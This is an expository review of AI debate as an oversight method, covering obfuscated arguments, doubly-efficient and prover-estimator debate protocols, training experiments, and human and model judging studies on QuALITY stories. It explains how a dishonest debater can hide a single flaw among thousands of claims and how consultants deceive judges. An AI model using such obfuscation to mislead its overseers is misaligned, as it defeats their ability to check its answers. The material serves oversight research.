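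Structured rounds made ambiguity a bigger problem. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement increases only if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, but an increase would make the water spill only if it means the ice and the air together. The debater used whichever meaning suited the claim under attack. The character limit left the honest debater too little room to explain the ambiguity reliably to a judge new to the idea of displacement.

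Barnes and colleagues dealt with this through cross-examination. Each time a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy has no information about which part of the argument is now under attack. If the copy answers "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it answers "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If several copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

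Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the team designed substitutes. In one, whenever an answer surprised the opponent, the debaters went back to the original statement and replayed the debate from there. In another, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered the question. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes named saved copies as one reason to expect more from AI debate than from debate between politicians. In theory, cross-examination extends what debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose shortest proofs may be exponentially long.

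The team added other rules for more specific problems.

| Problem | Rule added | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim is true, but together they mislead | Each round also asks which answer is better in light of everything said in it | The honest debater can attack the overall impression |
| It is unclear whether a claim counts as "true" | The judge compares two answers to a question | "Better" is easier to settle than "true" |
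| The dishonest debater keeps returning to the same question, so the debate never ends | A debater pays a small part of its score to choose the next topic | Stalling becomes costly |
| Two claims cannot both be true, but the honest debater does not know which is false | Both sides assess a claim on the assumption that its author's earlier claims are true | The honest debater can give the first claim 50% and the second 0% |

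Debaters also needed a way to express uncertainty that did not reward exaggeration. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever gave the better prediction, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The team therefore switched to a scoring rule that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. With a logarithmic score, for example, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points on its opponent if the claim is true and loses about 5.3 if it is false, so exaggeration loses on average.

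### Arguments too large to search

These rules mostly help a debater who knows what is wrong with the other side's argument. Barnes found a case where the rules were not enough while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She believed that, without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. She was fairly sure this was wrong but could not find the mistake. Under the rules, an argument counted as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it.

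Barnes and Christiano later described how to construct such **obfuscated arguments** deliberately:

1. Start with a false answer, F.
2. Choose a related claim, A, that has about a 50% chance of being true, so that neither debater knows whether it is.
3. Assert that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is true, it cannot imply F, because F is false. If A is false, then the assertion that it is true is the mistake.
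4. Defend each of the two assertions in the same way, with a new uncertain claim.

The second round produces four assertions, exactly one of which is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, only one of them false, and the debaters do not know which.

An argument with more branches grows even faster. Suppose a false claim rests on ten subclaims, each of those rests on ten more, and each of those on another ten. Only one subclaim at each level is flawed, and it supports the flawed claim above it. The bottom level then has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 claims, of which 999 are true.

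A debater who knows where the mistake is can reach it in three moves, but one who has to guess has a one-in-ten chance of choosing the right branch at each move. That debater finds the mistake in about 1 of 1,000 debates and loses the rest to the liar. A fourth level would add only one move but reduce the chance to 1 in 10,000. Having the judge check more claims helps only a little, since checking 100 of the 1,000 claims at random would find the mistake just 10% of the time.

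If the judge refused to trust any long argument, many true answers would lose. But whenever an honest debater gives a long argument, the opponent can reply that it must contain a mistake somewhere. Every claim the judge checks in the honest argument will be true, and so will almost every claim in the obfuscated one. In one honest physics argument, the largest gap between the debaters' probabilities for any single claim was about 100% versus 96%. The judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

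As far as the researchers could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that debate might fail when perfect play takes too much computation. The new finding was that people could often create this situation in ordinary language. But the evidence comes from a small group working on one subject. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically.

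### What this does to the hypothesis

Obfuscated arguments defeat one of the hypothesis's four claims, that an honest debater can win without far more computation than its opponent. In the illustration, the liar writes only 30 subclaims, ten at each of three levels, because the debate follows only one branch. The honest debater may have to search through 1,000 subclaims.

The PSPACE result of Irving and colleagues still holds for perfect play, because a debater with unlimited computing power would find the mistake. Obfuscated arguments also do not depend on bad judging, because a judge who was right about every claim they examined would still give the wrong verdict 999 times out of 1,000. Experiments with people could not establish whether training would lead a model to argue this way, but training would reward the strategy if the model discovered it.

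Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can rely on debate only where a random search would probably find a flaw if there were one. This could be because the argument is small enough to search, or because its conclusion would hold unless many of its claims were false. For example, if an argument had 1,000 claims and its conclusion could fail only if at least 100 of them were false, 30 random checks would expose a bad argument about 96% of the time.

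This is far less than the researchers had hoped for. In complexity terms, the limit falls from NEXP to MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who can also use random numbers. With enough computation to search the whole argument, the debaters could write it out, and a model trained to imitate a human judge could check every step. But a version of the argument that people can follow may be much longer than the calculation a model used to reach its answer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that it can be too long for the model to produce.

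### Attacking the style of argument

An honest debater might be able to win without finding the mistake, by showing that the same style of argument could lead to a false conclusion. Barnes and Christiano's simplest example is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is not prime, although nobody knew its factors when they wrote. The liar says it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, so it has none at all. The liar chooses X so that neither debater can tell which half of the argument is wrong. The honest debater could multiply two other large primes and point out that anyone who did not know them could use the same argument to "prove" that the product has no factors.

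Barnes and Christiano agreed that the RSA example would probably not fool a judge. The honest debater can prove that the number has factors with a standard test and a proof that the test works. Checking that proof is much easier than finding the factors, so if the opponent cannot find a mistake in it, there probably isn't one. The honest debater's failure to find the liar's mistake is much weaker evidence, because finding it would require solving a much harder problem.

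They found no comparable way to discredit the physics arguments. These arguments were long, and a single mistake could invalidate them, but the same was true of many honest arguments. The physics arguments also didn't follow the reasoning that would lead someone to the answer, but honest debaters too had to replace their intuitions with steps a layperson could check. Banning arguments with either feature would have ruled out honest ones as well.

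One reader suggested a separate debate about whether the opponent's argument was suspect. The reply under the post called this the obvious next step but expressed doubt that the honest debater could always justify the suspicion. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will become messy and another will stay clean, without being able to prove this to a layperson. In her interview with Filan, Barnes described debate as a poor or very inefficient way to draw out such knowledge. If a model defends a rule of thumb by saying it worked on all its training data, checking the claim could mean going through all that data.

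Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments at the start and quote from each other's. This would work only for arguments short enough to write out.

Barnes and Christiano showed that a debater must be able to convince the judge that an argument is bad, not just know it. They had no general solution, but they did not prove that an honest debater could never expose an obfuscated argument. Most later attempts to fix the problem, from 2023 onwards, have changed the formal rules of debate instead of relying on the judge to recognise a suspicious style.

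## Debate rules designed to protect the honest debater, 2023 to 2026

Buhl and colleagues list obfuscated arguments among the problems that would have to be solved before a developer could rely on debate. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras have proposed two sets of rules to try to solve this one. Their 2023 rules require the dishonest debater to write out the whole argument, and their 2025 rules let the honest debater win without finding the flaw in the opponent's argument.

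### Writing the whole argument out

In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, Alice and Bob dispute the result of a procedure, meaning a list of instructions in code or ordinary language. The name refers to limits on both the honest debater, who may do only slightly more work than it takes to carry out the procedure, and the judge, who must do far less. The dishonest debater must lose even with unlimited computing power.

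The simplest version uses cross-examination. Alice writes a record of every step, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge checks that step against the few earlier entries it depends on. If the procedure has 1,000 steps, Bob may have to check all of them, but the judge checks only one.

If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one step in her record does not follow from the steps before it, and Bob can find that step by carrying out the procedure himself. If her record is right, any step he points to will pass when checked. This proof works for every procedure that finishes in polynomial time.

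An obfuscated argument loses its advantage under these rules. The liar in the earlier example has to write out all 1,000 bottom-level claims in a form people could check one by one, so searching them takes Bob about as much work as writing them takes the liar.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version without saved copies of the debaters, based on the kind of halving that settled the dispute about primes. Alice describes the state of the computation at its midpoint, and Bob says which half contains a mistake. They repeat this on the half he chose until one step remains. Bob can always pick the right half because he can compute the true state at the midpoint. The judge has more to read in this version, since each description covers everything the computation holds in memory.

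### Human judgement as an oracle

Some steps in a procedure, such as deciding whether a study has a clear flaw, require human judgement because no program can settle them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat this judgement as an oracle, which in complexity theory is a black box that answers a question in a single step. The debaters predict the oracle's answers from what they have learned about people, while the judge asks actual people. Only the judge's questions require people's time, and the number of these questions need not grow with the length of the procedure.

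One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The researcher plans to search the literature, drop studies with clear flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and run a statistical analysis. Alice carries out the plan and records her reasons. Suppose she drops a study and estimates a 3/4 chance that a person would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob challenges this estimate, the judge asks human raters whether they see one. Alice wins if the share who do is close enough to 3/4, and otherwise Bob wins. In a further version, Alice devises the plan herself and has to justify it, and Bob may challenge the justification too.

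In this version, each judgement is random because people disagree, so the debaters must draw an answer before the procedure can continue. Each debater contributes a random number without controlling the other's, and the two numbers together determine the draw. This deals with a problem the 2018 paper left open, in which Alice picks chance events that suit her.

The guarantee requires many human judgements when the final answer is sensitive to small changes in these probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number K. If no judgement's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final answer must change by less than K × δ. The number of judgements required grows with K².

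Suppose a contract is sound only if people approve each of its 1,000 clauses. If every clause is certain to be approved, so is the contract. If each clause has a 99.9% chance, the contract's chance falls to only 37%. K, the ratio of the drop in the contract's chance to the drop in each clause's chance, is then at least 632. The number of human judgements needed grows with the square of K, so debate saves nothing over having people read the whole contract. For a procedure that averages 1,000 judgements, K is about 1.

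Even then, the theorem doesn't give a realistic estimate of the resources a debate would need. For K = 1, the constants in the written protocol require tens of millions of samples of the disputed judgement. The honest side is also guaranteed to win only 60% of such debates, although the majority result of 101 repetitions would be right about 98% of the time.

### Why people must be able to check the procedure

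These results apply only if a careful person with enough time could check the full record. The judge examines a single step, which is informative only if a wrong answer must leave a visible mistake in the record and a right answer can be supported without one. If a model reaches its answer in a way that nobody can write out as checkable steps, Alice has no record to submit. The physicists' hunches in OpenAI's experiments raised a similar problem.

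Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that very capable systems may perform feasible computations that have no record of reasonable length that a human could check. The 2018 scheme covered some arguments of this kind because its debaters never had to write them out, but not requiring this also left the scheme open to obfuscation.

The debaters must also predict human judgements very accurately, and those judgements must be right. If people systematically misjudge some kind of study, debate will confirm that Alice correctly predicted their mistaken judgement. The theorem allows for disagreement between raters, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the oracle is wrong about a whole subset of questions.

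They would also keep the debate running after training, without human judges. A user would trust Alice's output as long as Bob raised no objection. This takes more computation than the 2018 plan, in which the user could take the trained model's answer without a further debate.

### Estimating where the mistake might be

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) returned to debates that follow one branch of a large argument. They compare the 2023 rules to asking a programmer for documentation so complete that it answers every possible criticism in advance. Code reviewers can often tell where bugs are likely without finding one, and can ask for more tests there. The new rules similarly reward the critic for doubting the claims that are likely to be wrong, even without finding a specific error.

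Alice, the proposer, is the prover, and Bob, the critic, is the estimator. A debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
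4. The rules compare what these probabilities imply for the main claim with Bob's earlier figure. If the two differ in the direction Alice named, she gains and Bob loses the same amount. If they differ in the other direction, she pays him.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the main claim of the next round.
6. In the last round a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice gains or loses according to how far off Bob was and whether she named the right direction.

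In the older recursive rules, the opponent chose which subclaim to attack, so the opponent had to know where the flaw was. Here Alice chooses the subclaim and has to show that Bob's probabilities are wrong, which she cannot do if neither of them can locate a flaw.

### One debate with numbers

Suppose the question is whether most of nine trials found that a drug works. Six did, so Alice correctly answers yes. The debate has one round of splitting and then a human check. Alice's opening reward is 1/9 times the probability Bob gave to her answer. The comparison in step 4 has a weight of 1/3, and the human check has a weight of 1.

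If Bob is honest, he says 100%. Alice earns 1/9, or 0.111, and nothing afterwards, because he makes no errors.

If Bob instead says 40%, Alice's opening reward falls to 0.044. She replies that his figure is too low and splits the claim into nine subclaims, one for each trial. If Bob then tells the truth about the trials, his answers imply a probability of 100% for the main claim, 60 points above his earlier figure, and Alice earns a third of the difference, 0.2.

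Bob can also keep his story consistent by saying there is a 60% chance that two of the six favourable trials found no effect after all, without saying which two. That would leave four favourable trials out of nine, so his 40% still stands. But each of the six now has only an 80% chance of having found an effect. Alice picks one, a person looks it up and confirms that it found an effect, and she earns the missing 0.2.

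| Alice's average reward | Bob honest | Bob lies, then admits the truth | Bob lies consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| Comparison with the subclaims | 0 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Human check | 0 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Total | 0.111 | 0.244 | 0.244 |

Bob lost 0.133 with either way of lying. Spreading the lie over the trials cut his error from 60 points to 20, but the next payment was three times larger.

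### The stability condition

This works because no small error about individual trials can overturn the majority. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability, and define it with a number ρ. Let z be the true answers to the subclaims, and let M be the rule that turns answers to the subclaims into a conclusion. Draw another set of answers, z′, from any probability distribution that gets each single subclaim wrong with probability at most ε. The split is ρ-stable if, for every ε > 0 and every such distribution,

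P[M(z′) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρ × ε.

This must hold for every claim the debate might reach through Alice's splits. The 2025 preprint used a different definition, under which the main theorem was wrong. The corrected version of July 2026 uses the definition given here.

The nine trials satisfy the condition with ρ = 3. On average, a distribution of this kind overturns at most 6ε of the six favourable trials. The majority changes only if at least two of those six are overturned, so it changes with probability at most 3ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a similar example with ρ = 4, in which two thirds of the studies in a large literature favour a drug.

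A 20-step proof in which every step must hold does not satisfy the condition with ρ = 3. Bob can say that exactly one step is false and that each step is equally likely to be the false one. He is then wrong about each step by only 5 percentage points but wrong about the conclusion by 100, so ρ must be at least 20.

Under the payments above, this makes lying profitable. Suppose Bob again says 40% although the proof is right. His 60-point error, spread over 20 steps, is 3 points per step. Alice earns 0.044 at the opening and 0.03 from the human check, for a total of 0.074. If Bob had been honest, he would have paid her 0.111.

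Developers could set ρ to 20 and shrink the early rewards accordingly. Any split into 20 subclaims would then satisfy the condition, but the rewards would be too weak to train on. In the earlier example with three levels of ten subclaims, a guessing opponent found the flaw about once in 1,000 debates. With three levels, prover-estimator debate needs on the order of ρ³ debates to produce a useful signal. That is 27 debates if ρ is 3, but if all ten subclaims must hold, ρ is 10 and the number is 1,000 again.

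### What happens to an obfuscated argument

Suppose the main claim is false and Alice defends it with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for her argument to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which.

Under the new rules, Bob gives the main claim a probability of zero and each subclaim 90%, and adds that exactly one subclaim is false. Alice earns nothing at the opening, and nothing from the comparison because Bob's figures are consistent. Any subclaim she picks will be true nine times in ten. If she says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 in nine debates and loses 0.9 in the tenth, which averages to zero. Saying it is too high also averages zero.

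The main theorem generalises these examples. With d levels of splitting, an honest Alice can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however powerful Bob is, if her splits are stable and she knows the answer to every subclaim they lead to. For every strategy of Alice's, there is also a Bob, with no great advantage in computation, who limits her average reward to that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin. If Alice answers 70% of questions correctly, this Bob limits her to little more than 70% of the honest reward, so she does best by answering correctly.

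The first half of the proof follows the nine trials. From one round to the next, Bob can dilute an error by at most a factor of ρ without contradicting himself. Because the payments grow by the same factor, he never gains by starting to lie.

The proof constructs a good Bob by starting with one who treats every combination of answers to the subclaims as equally likely. As long as some test built from Alice's own strategy can distinguish his probabilities from the truth on average, the construction adjusts those probabilities to reduce the difference. This method is online gradient descent, and a standard result limits how many adjustments it can need. When no such test is left, Alice has no profitable way of contradicting Bob.

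Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody can run this construction, because each adjustment compares Bob's probabilities with the true answers, and finding those answers may take exponential computation. The proof shows that a suitable and fairly small Bob exists, but it does not show whether training would find him.

Bob's size also grows quickly with the number of subclaims. For q subclaims, the bound contains a factor of 2^(3q), which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The theorem also assumes that Bob can call on Alice's abilities at every step, as he could if both were copies of one model, so it does not cover a Bob who faces a much stronger model.

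The theorem applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice first commits to a strategy and Bob then finds his best response. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. They also point out that developers could detect a failure from Alice's average reward, which stays below a known level unless she answers nearly all questions correctly.

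### Safe, but perhaps not useful

If Alice is honest but her argument is unstable, Bob can beat her by spreading small doubts, and the judge rejects a correct answer. Under the theorem, a liar does not benefit from an unstable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as a requirement for usefulness, not for safety.

They add that the rules can fail when evidence only looks independent. One way to make an argument stable is to support each claim with many independent pieces of evidence and let the majority decide. But if, for example, 20 reports all rely on one faulty dataset, the majority can be wrong and the rules will not detect it. Safety then depends on somebody establishing independence by other means.

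This may not solve the problem that Barnes and Christiano described. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the post that announced the protocol, Barnes was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A judge could already have stopped liars by rejecting every long and delicate argument, but that would also have rejected many honest ones, and the new rules have the same drawback.

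This objection seems right about arguments in which every step must hold, including most mathematical proofs and probably many of the physics arguments from 2019 and 2020. The new rules do allow long arguments that still hold despite some errors, without requiring anyone to find a flaw. The value of this depends on how many important questions have such arguments, which nobody has measured. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that Lean proofs will cover the mathematical parts of an argument and that prover-estimator debate will cover the parts that rest on uncertain evidence.

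### How much the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues asked how little of a debate a judge with limited time can read and still reach the right verdict. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits (0s and 1s) that the judge must inspect for the honest debater to be able to force the right verdict. This number includes bits from both the question and the transcript. The full transcript can be far longer than the part the judge inspects.

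Suppose a circuit, a network of simple logic gates, can compute the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob writes the number of a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's number, the output of that gate and its two inputs. For a circuit with 1,048,576 gates, the judge reads 20 bits for the number and one bit each for the output and the two inputs. In general, the judge needs at most log₂(size) + 3 bits, where size is the number of gates.

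The same method can shorten other debates. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out every step of the calculation the judge would have used to reach a verdict, and Bob points to a mistake in it. The judge checks only that step. For every problem in PSPACE, the judge therefore needs to read a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. The converse also holds if the judge is allowed some fixed extra information for each question length.

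No rules can do much better. Each bit the judge reads gives two options for what to read next, so 20 bits allow for about a million places to look. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must read at least 20 bits. Letting the judge choose places at random saves at most about three bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit question needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. Their proof supports a slightly weaker claim, because 20 is the minimum. If the number of gates in the judge's original calculation were the cube of the question's length, the bound would be 63 queries, which is still a tiny part of the transcript.

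The bound measures the number of bits, not the effort needed to understand them. Checking one logic gate is trivial, but one step of a legal or medical argument may take an expert an afternoon. The theorem also doesn't cover the effort of producing the transcript, and it applies only if the debaters know the judge's full calculation, so the judge can't be a person or a large language model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how questions about human values would change the bit count.

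The assumption that matters most for obfuscation is that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the faulty gate, however well Alice has hidden it. In the example with 1,000 claims, the obstacle was finding the flaw, not the time needed to read the claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with realistic computing limits as an open problem.

### An attempt to train it

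Hannah Guan and Charles Hou of Harvard University trained language models on prover-estimator debate and presented the results at a 2026 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). They report in *When Debate Fails* (2026) that the theory's assumptions broke down in practice.

The experiments used small Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and at each size one model served as both prover and estimator. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover split this claim into subclaims, the estimator assigned them probabilities, and the prover chose where to continue. Two larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge, using a majority vote over several checks.

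Guan and Hou updated the estimator after every batch of debates, using the larger models' verdicts as labels and minimising its Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome. They updated the prover after every fifth batch by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Neither the estimator nor the prover clearly learned anything. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without steadily improving. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its outputs barely moved away from the original model's. The larger models did no better, although the largest trained for 120 rounds over four days.

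A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model suggests why. The prover's first subclaim did not represent the main claim, and the next subclaim was barely related to the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it had access to the passage.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way reinforcement learning changes a model. They call it "structural rather than artifacts of scale". However, in their limitations they also list small models, shallow debates and poor subclaims as likely causes, and they say the results do not refute the framework.

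The results hardly count against the theorem. It applies when the prover knows the answers to its subclaims, the splits are stable and both sides play close to their best, and none of these conditions held here. A prover whose subclaims have no bearing on the claim has not split it. The negative rewards are also consistent with the theory, under which a prover that rarely answers correctly should receive a low reward, though Guan and Hou's reward was not exactly the one in the protocol.

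Guan and Hou also provide little evidence about obfuscation, because they included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws and did not measure whether the prover hid any. They report a comparison with untrained versions of the same models but give no figures for answer accuracy.

The training run was probably too short to support a claim about incentives. With up to 100 batches and an update after every fifth, the smallest prover received at most 20 updates. If a model barely changes after 20 updates, the incentive may be bad or the training may have been too short. A useful control would have been to reward the same model directly for correct answers over the same number of updates. If that had worked and debate had not, the case against debate would be much stronger.

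The estimator's failure is harder to dismiss because the estimator received many more updates than the prover, as well as labels for intermediate subclaims, which the theory does not provide. It still did not learn reliable probabilities. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists, and this run is weak evidence that ordinary training may not find one easily. Guan and Hou suggest training the estimator alone first, on a cleaned set of subclaims, and testing it against hidden flaws only after joint training is stable.

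## Debates about a text the judge cannot read, 2022 to 2024

Four studies between 2022 and 2024 tested whether free-form arguments help a judge answer questions in ordinary language. All four used the same collection of reading-comprehension questions. Two found no benefit, and two found that debate helped.

### A story in place of expertise

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) created the QuALITY collection to provide questions that nobody could reliably answer by skimming. They collected 381 texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words, most of them old science-fiction stories, and paid writers to read each one in full and write four-option multiple-choice questions about it. Some readers then answered with no time limit, while others had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more to choose an answer. A question counts as hard if most of the hurried readers got it wrong. About half of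 the 6,737 questions are hard, and on these a majority vote of three unhurried readers is right 89% of the time.

Debate researchers usually keep only two answers to each question, the right one and the wrong one that readers found most tempting. In the hidden-text setup, the debaters can read the story, but the judge sees only the question, the two answers, and whatever the debaters write and quote. Hiding the story imitates the lack of knowledge a person would have when judging a far more capable model. Fiction suits this purpose because a judge can rarely use general knowledge to work out what happens in an obscure story.

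Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also had a practical reason for hiding the text from the judge. They had first tried debates in which a GPT-4 judge knew as much as the GPT-4 debaters. On nine of ten standard tests, these debates did worse than a single model answering alone. GPT-4 debaters did not help a weaker judge, Claude 2, either. A judge who can work on a question alone may ignore the debaters, but a judge who has not seen the story has to rely on them. Researchers therefore chose the hidden-text setup partly because debate was more likely to work there.

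The setup imitates only a gap in information between the judge and the debaters. The judge may reason just as well as they do, and each quotation supplies some of the missing information. The setup does not cover a judge who has the whole text but cannot follow a difficult argument about it.

### Two studies that found no benefit

The earliest of the four studies, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), let each judge see the story, but only for 90 seconds. Fourteen hired writers read the stories and argued for assigned answers, some right and some wrong, in at most 500 characters. They also picked one to three supporting quotations. A writer earned 10 cents each time a judge chose a right answer the writer had defended, and 50 cents each time a judge chose a wrong one, because wrong answers were harder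 to defend. The published collection contains 2,944 arguments, half of them for right answers.

The 194 judges came from Mechanical Turk. With the story alone, they were right between 62.5% and 70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong option. Adding the quotations raised this to between 72% and 74%. Accuracy did not improve further when the judges also saw the arguments, ranging from 68% to 72%.

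The opposing arguments in this study never responded to each other, so adding rebuttals might have helped. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) by hiring writers to rebut each of the existing arguments. The judges were the better half of a group of 32. They again had access to the story and could take up to five minutes for each decision.

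When judges had the story and quotations, they chose the right answer 74.8% of the time and the wrong one 17.5% of the time, and otherwise abstained. When they also had arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference was not statistically significant, and it shrank when the researchers changed the payments so that abstaining paid better unless a judge was at least 75% sure. Judges then chose the wrong answer about 13% of the time with or without arguments.

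Careless writing probably doesn't explain this. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments on a ten-point scale, and the averages ranged from 7.1 to 7.9. Most of the counter-arguments responded to the argument they attacked. However, some questions were about things like a story's mood, where both answers were partly defensible, and it is hard to see how any debate could settle those.

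### Competitive debaters as experts

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, gave the judge no direct access to the story. Nineteen people, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time, then alternated. Each turn allowed 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be exact quotations from the story, which the software highlighted as genuine.

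After each round, the judge had to state a probability for each answer and decide whether to continue, and could also ask questions. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. Before that deduction, a judge who gave the right answer 80% lost 0.32 points, and one who gave it 20% lost 2.32. This scoring rule rewarded honest probabilities and discouraged judges from prolonging the debate until they had seen most of the story.

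The study also introduced consultancy as a comparison. The researchers assigned the consultant's answer at random, so it was wrong about half the time. The consultant could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater, so both formats had the same amount of text per round. In some sessions GPT-4 replaced the human experts, but all the judges were people.

| Experts | Sessions | Average rounds | Judge accuracy |
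|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 154 | 2.7 | 84% |
| People, consultancy | 96 | 4.0 | 74% |
| GPT-4, debate | 87 | 3.8 | 78% |
| GPT-4, consultancy | 76 | 4.2 | 80% |

Human debate's ten-point lead was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and remained so after adjusting for differences between judges (p = 0.049). The researchers had also begun collecting debates months before consultancies, with a somewhat different mix of people.

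The judges' scores suggest a larger difference between debate and consultancy than their accuracy does. Scores averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. A judge who gave each answer a 50% probability at the start and stopped there would have scored −1. So although consultancy judges picked the right answer three times out of four, they lost more points through confident mistakes and extra rounds than they had gained.

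Michael and colleagues read through the wrong verdicts from human debate and human consultancy, about 25 of each. In 52% of the consultancy mistakes, the judge had failed to get crucial evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent could have quoted that evidence. The most common problem in the debate mistakes, found in 46% of them, was that the honest debater had missed useful evidence. In a quarter, the judge had ended the debate after one round, before either debater could rebut the other.

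GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted much less of the story than people did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates was repetition. It was also poor at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended a wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it defended a right one. Human consultants defending a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4's consultancies may have done as well as its debates because there was less deception for an opponent to expose.

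Obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem in this study, unlike in OpenAI's physics debates, probably in part because a debater could often answer a false claim about a story by quoting a few lines. The human debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. In the physics debates, a quotation could not have shown whether a long chain of claims about water pressure contained a mistake.

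### The objection to forced consultancy

Consultancy may be too weak a comparison. If the model chose its own answer, it might well be right far more than half the time, and a judge who usually believed it would do well.

Judges in the study were right in 60% of the sessions with dishonest human consultants and 74% of all sessions with human consultants, which implies about 88% with honest ones if the two kinds were equally common. If 90% of the consultants had been honest, the same judges would have been right about 85% of the time, slightly more often than in the debates. This estimate is rough because judges would also trust consultants more if they knew that most were honest.

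Michael and colleagues defended the comparison with consultancy as a worst case of RLHF. A consultant told to defend a false answer imitates a model that has learned only to sound truthful. Because consultants defend the true and false answers equally often, the judge also starts with the same odds as in a debate.

This is a good defence if the question is whether an opponent helps to expose a liar. It doesn't show that debate gives better answers than RLHF, since nobody has shown that ordinary training makes a model lie half the time. A fairer test of that claim would let the consultant choose its answer, as the August 2026 rerun of the image experiment did. Fabien Roger discussed such a setup for untrusted models in his March 2024 post *Open consultancy*, which *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites.

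### Model debaters with human and model judges

Khan and colleagues kept the hidden text and forced consultancy but used language models as the experts throughout. In their main trial, two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated for three rounds, writing their arguments at the same time. Debaters could write up to 150 words per argument and consultants up to 300, so no transcript exceeded 900 words.

The researchers selected the 21 human judges without using the right answers, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. These judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. GPT-4-Turbo and other language models also served as judges. The model-judge figures in the table are for GPT-4-Turbo.

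| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The "no help" judges saw only the question and the two answers. The human "no help" accuracy comes from a later trial with 24 different questions, so the 28-point gain is approximate. The ten-point lead over consultancy is more reliable because the debate and consultancy judges answered the same 47 questions. It also matches the lead that Michael and colleagues had found with human debaters. In preliminary trials, which used other questions and prompts, human accuracy ranged from 86% to 92% in debates where the judge asked no questions.

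GPT-4-Turbo may have seen these public-domain stories in training, but it scored 48% without help, about what guessing would give. Any such exposure apparently did not help it answer the questions.

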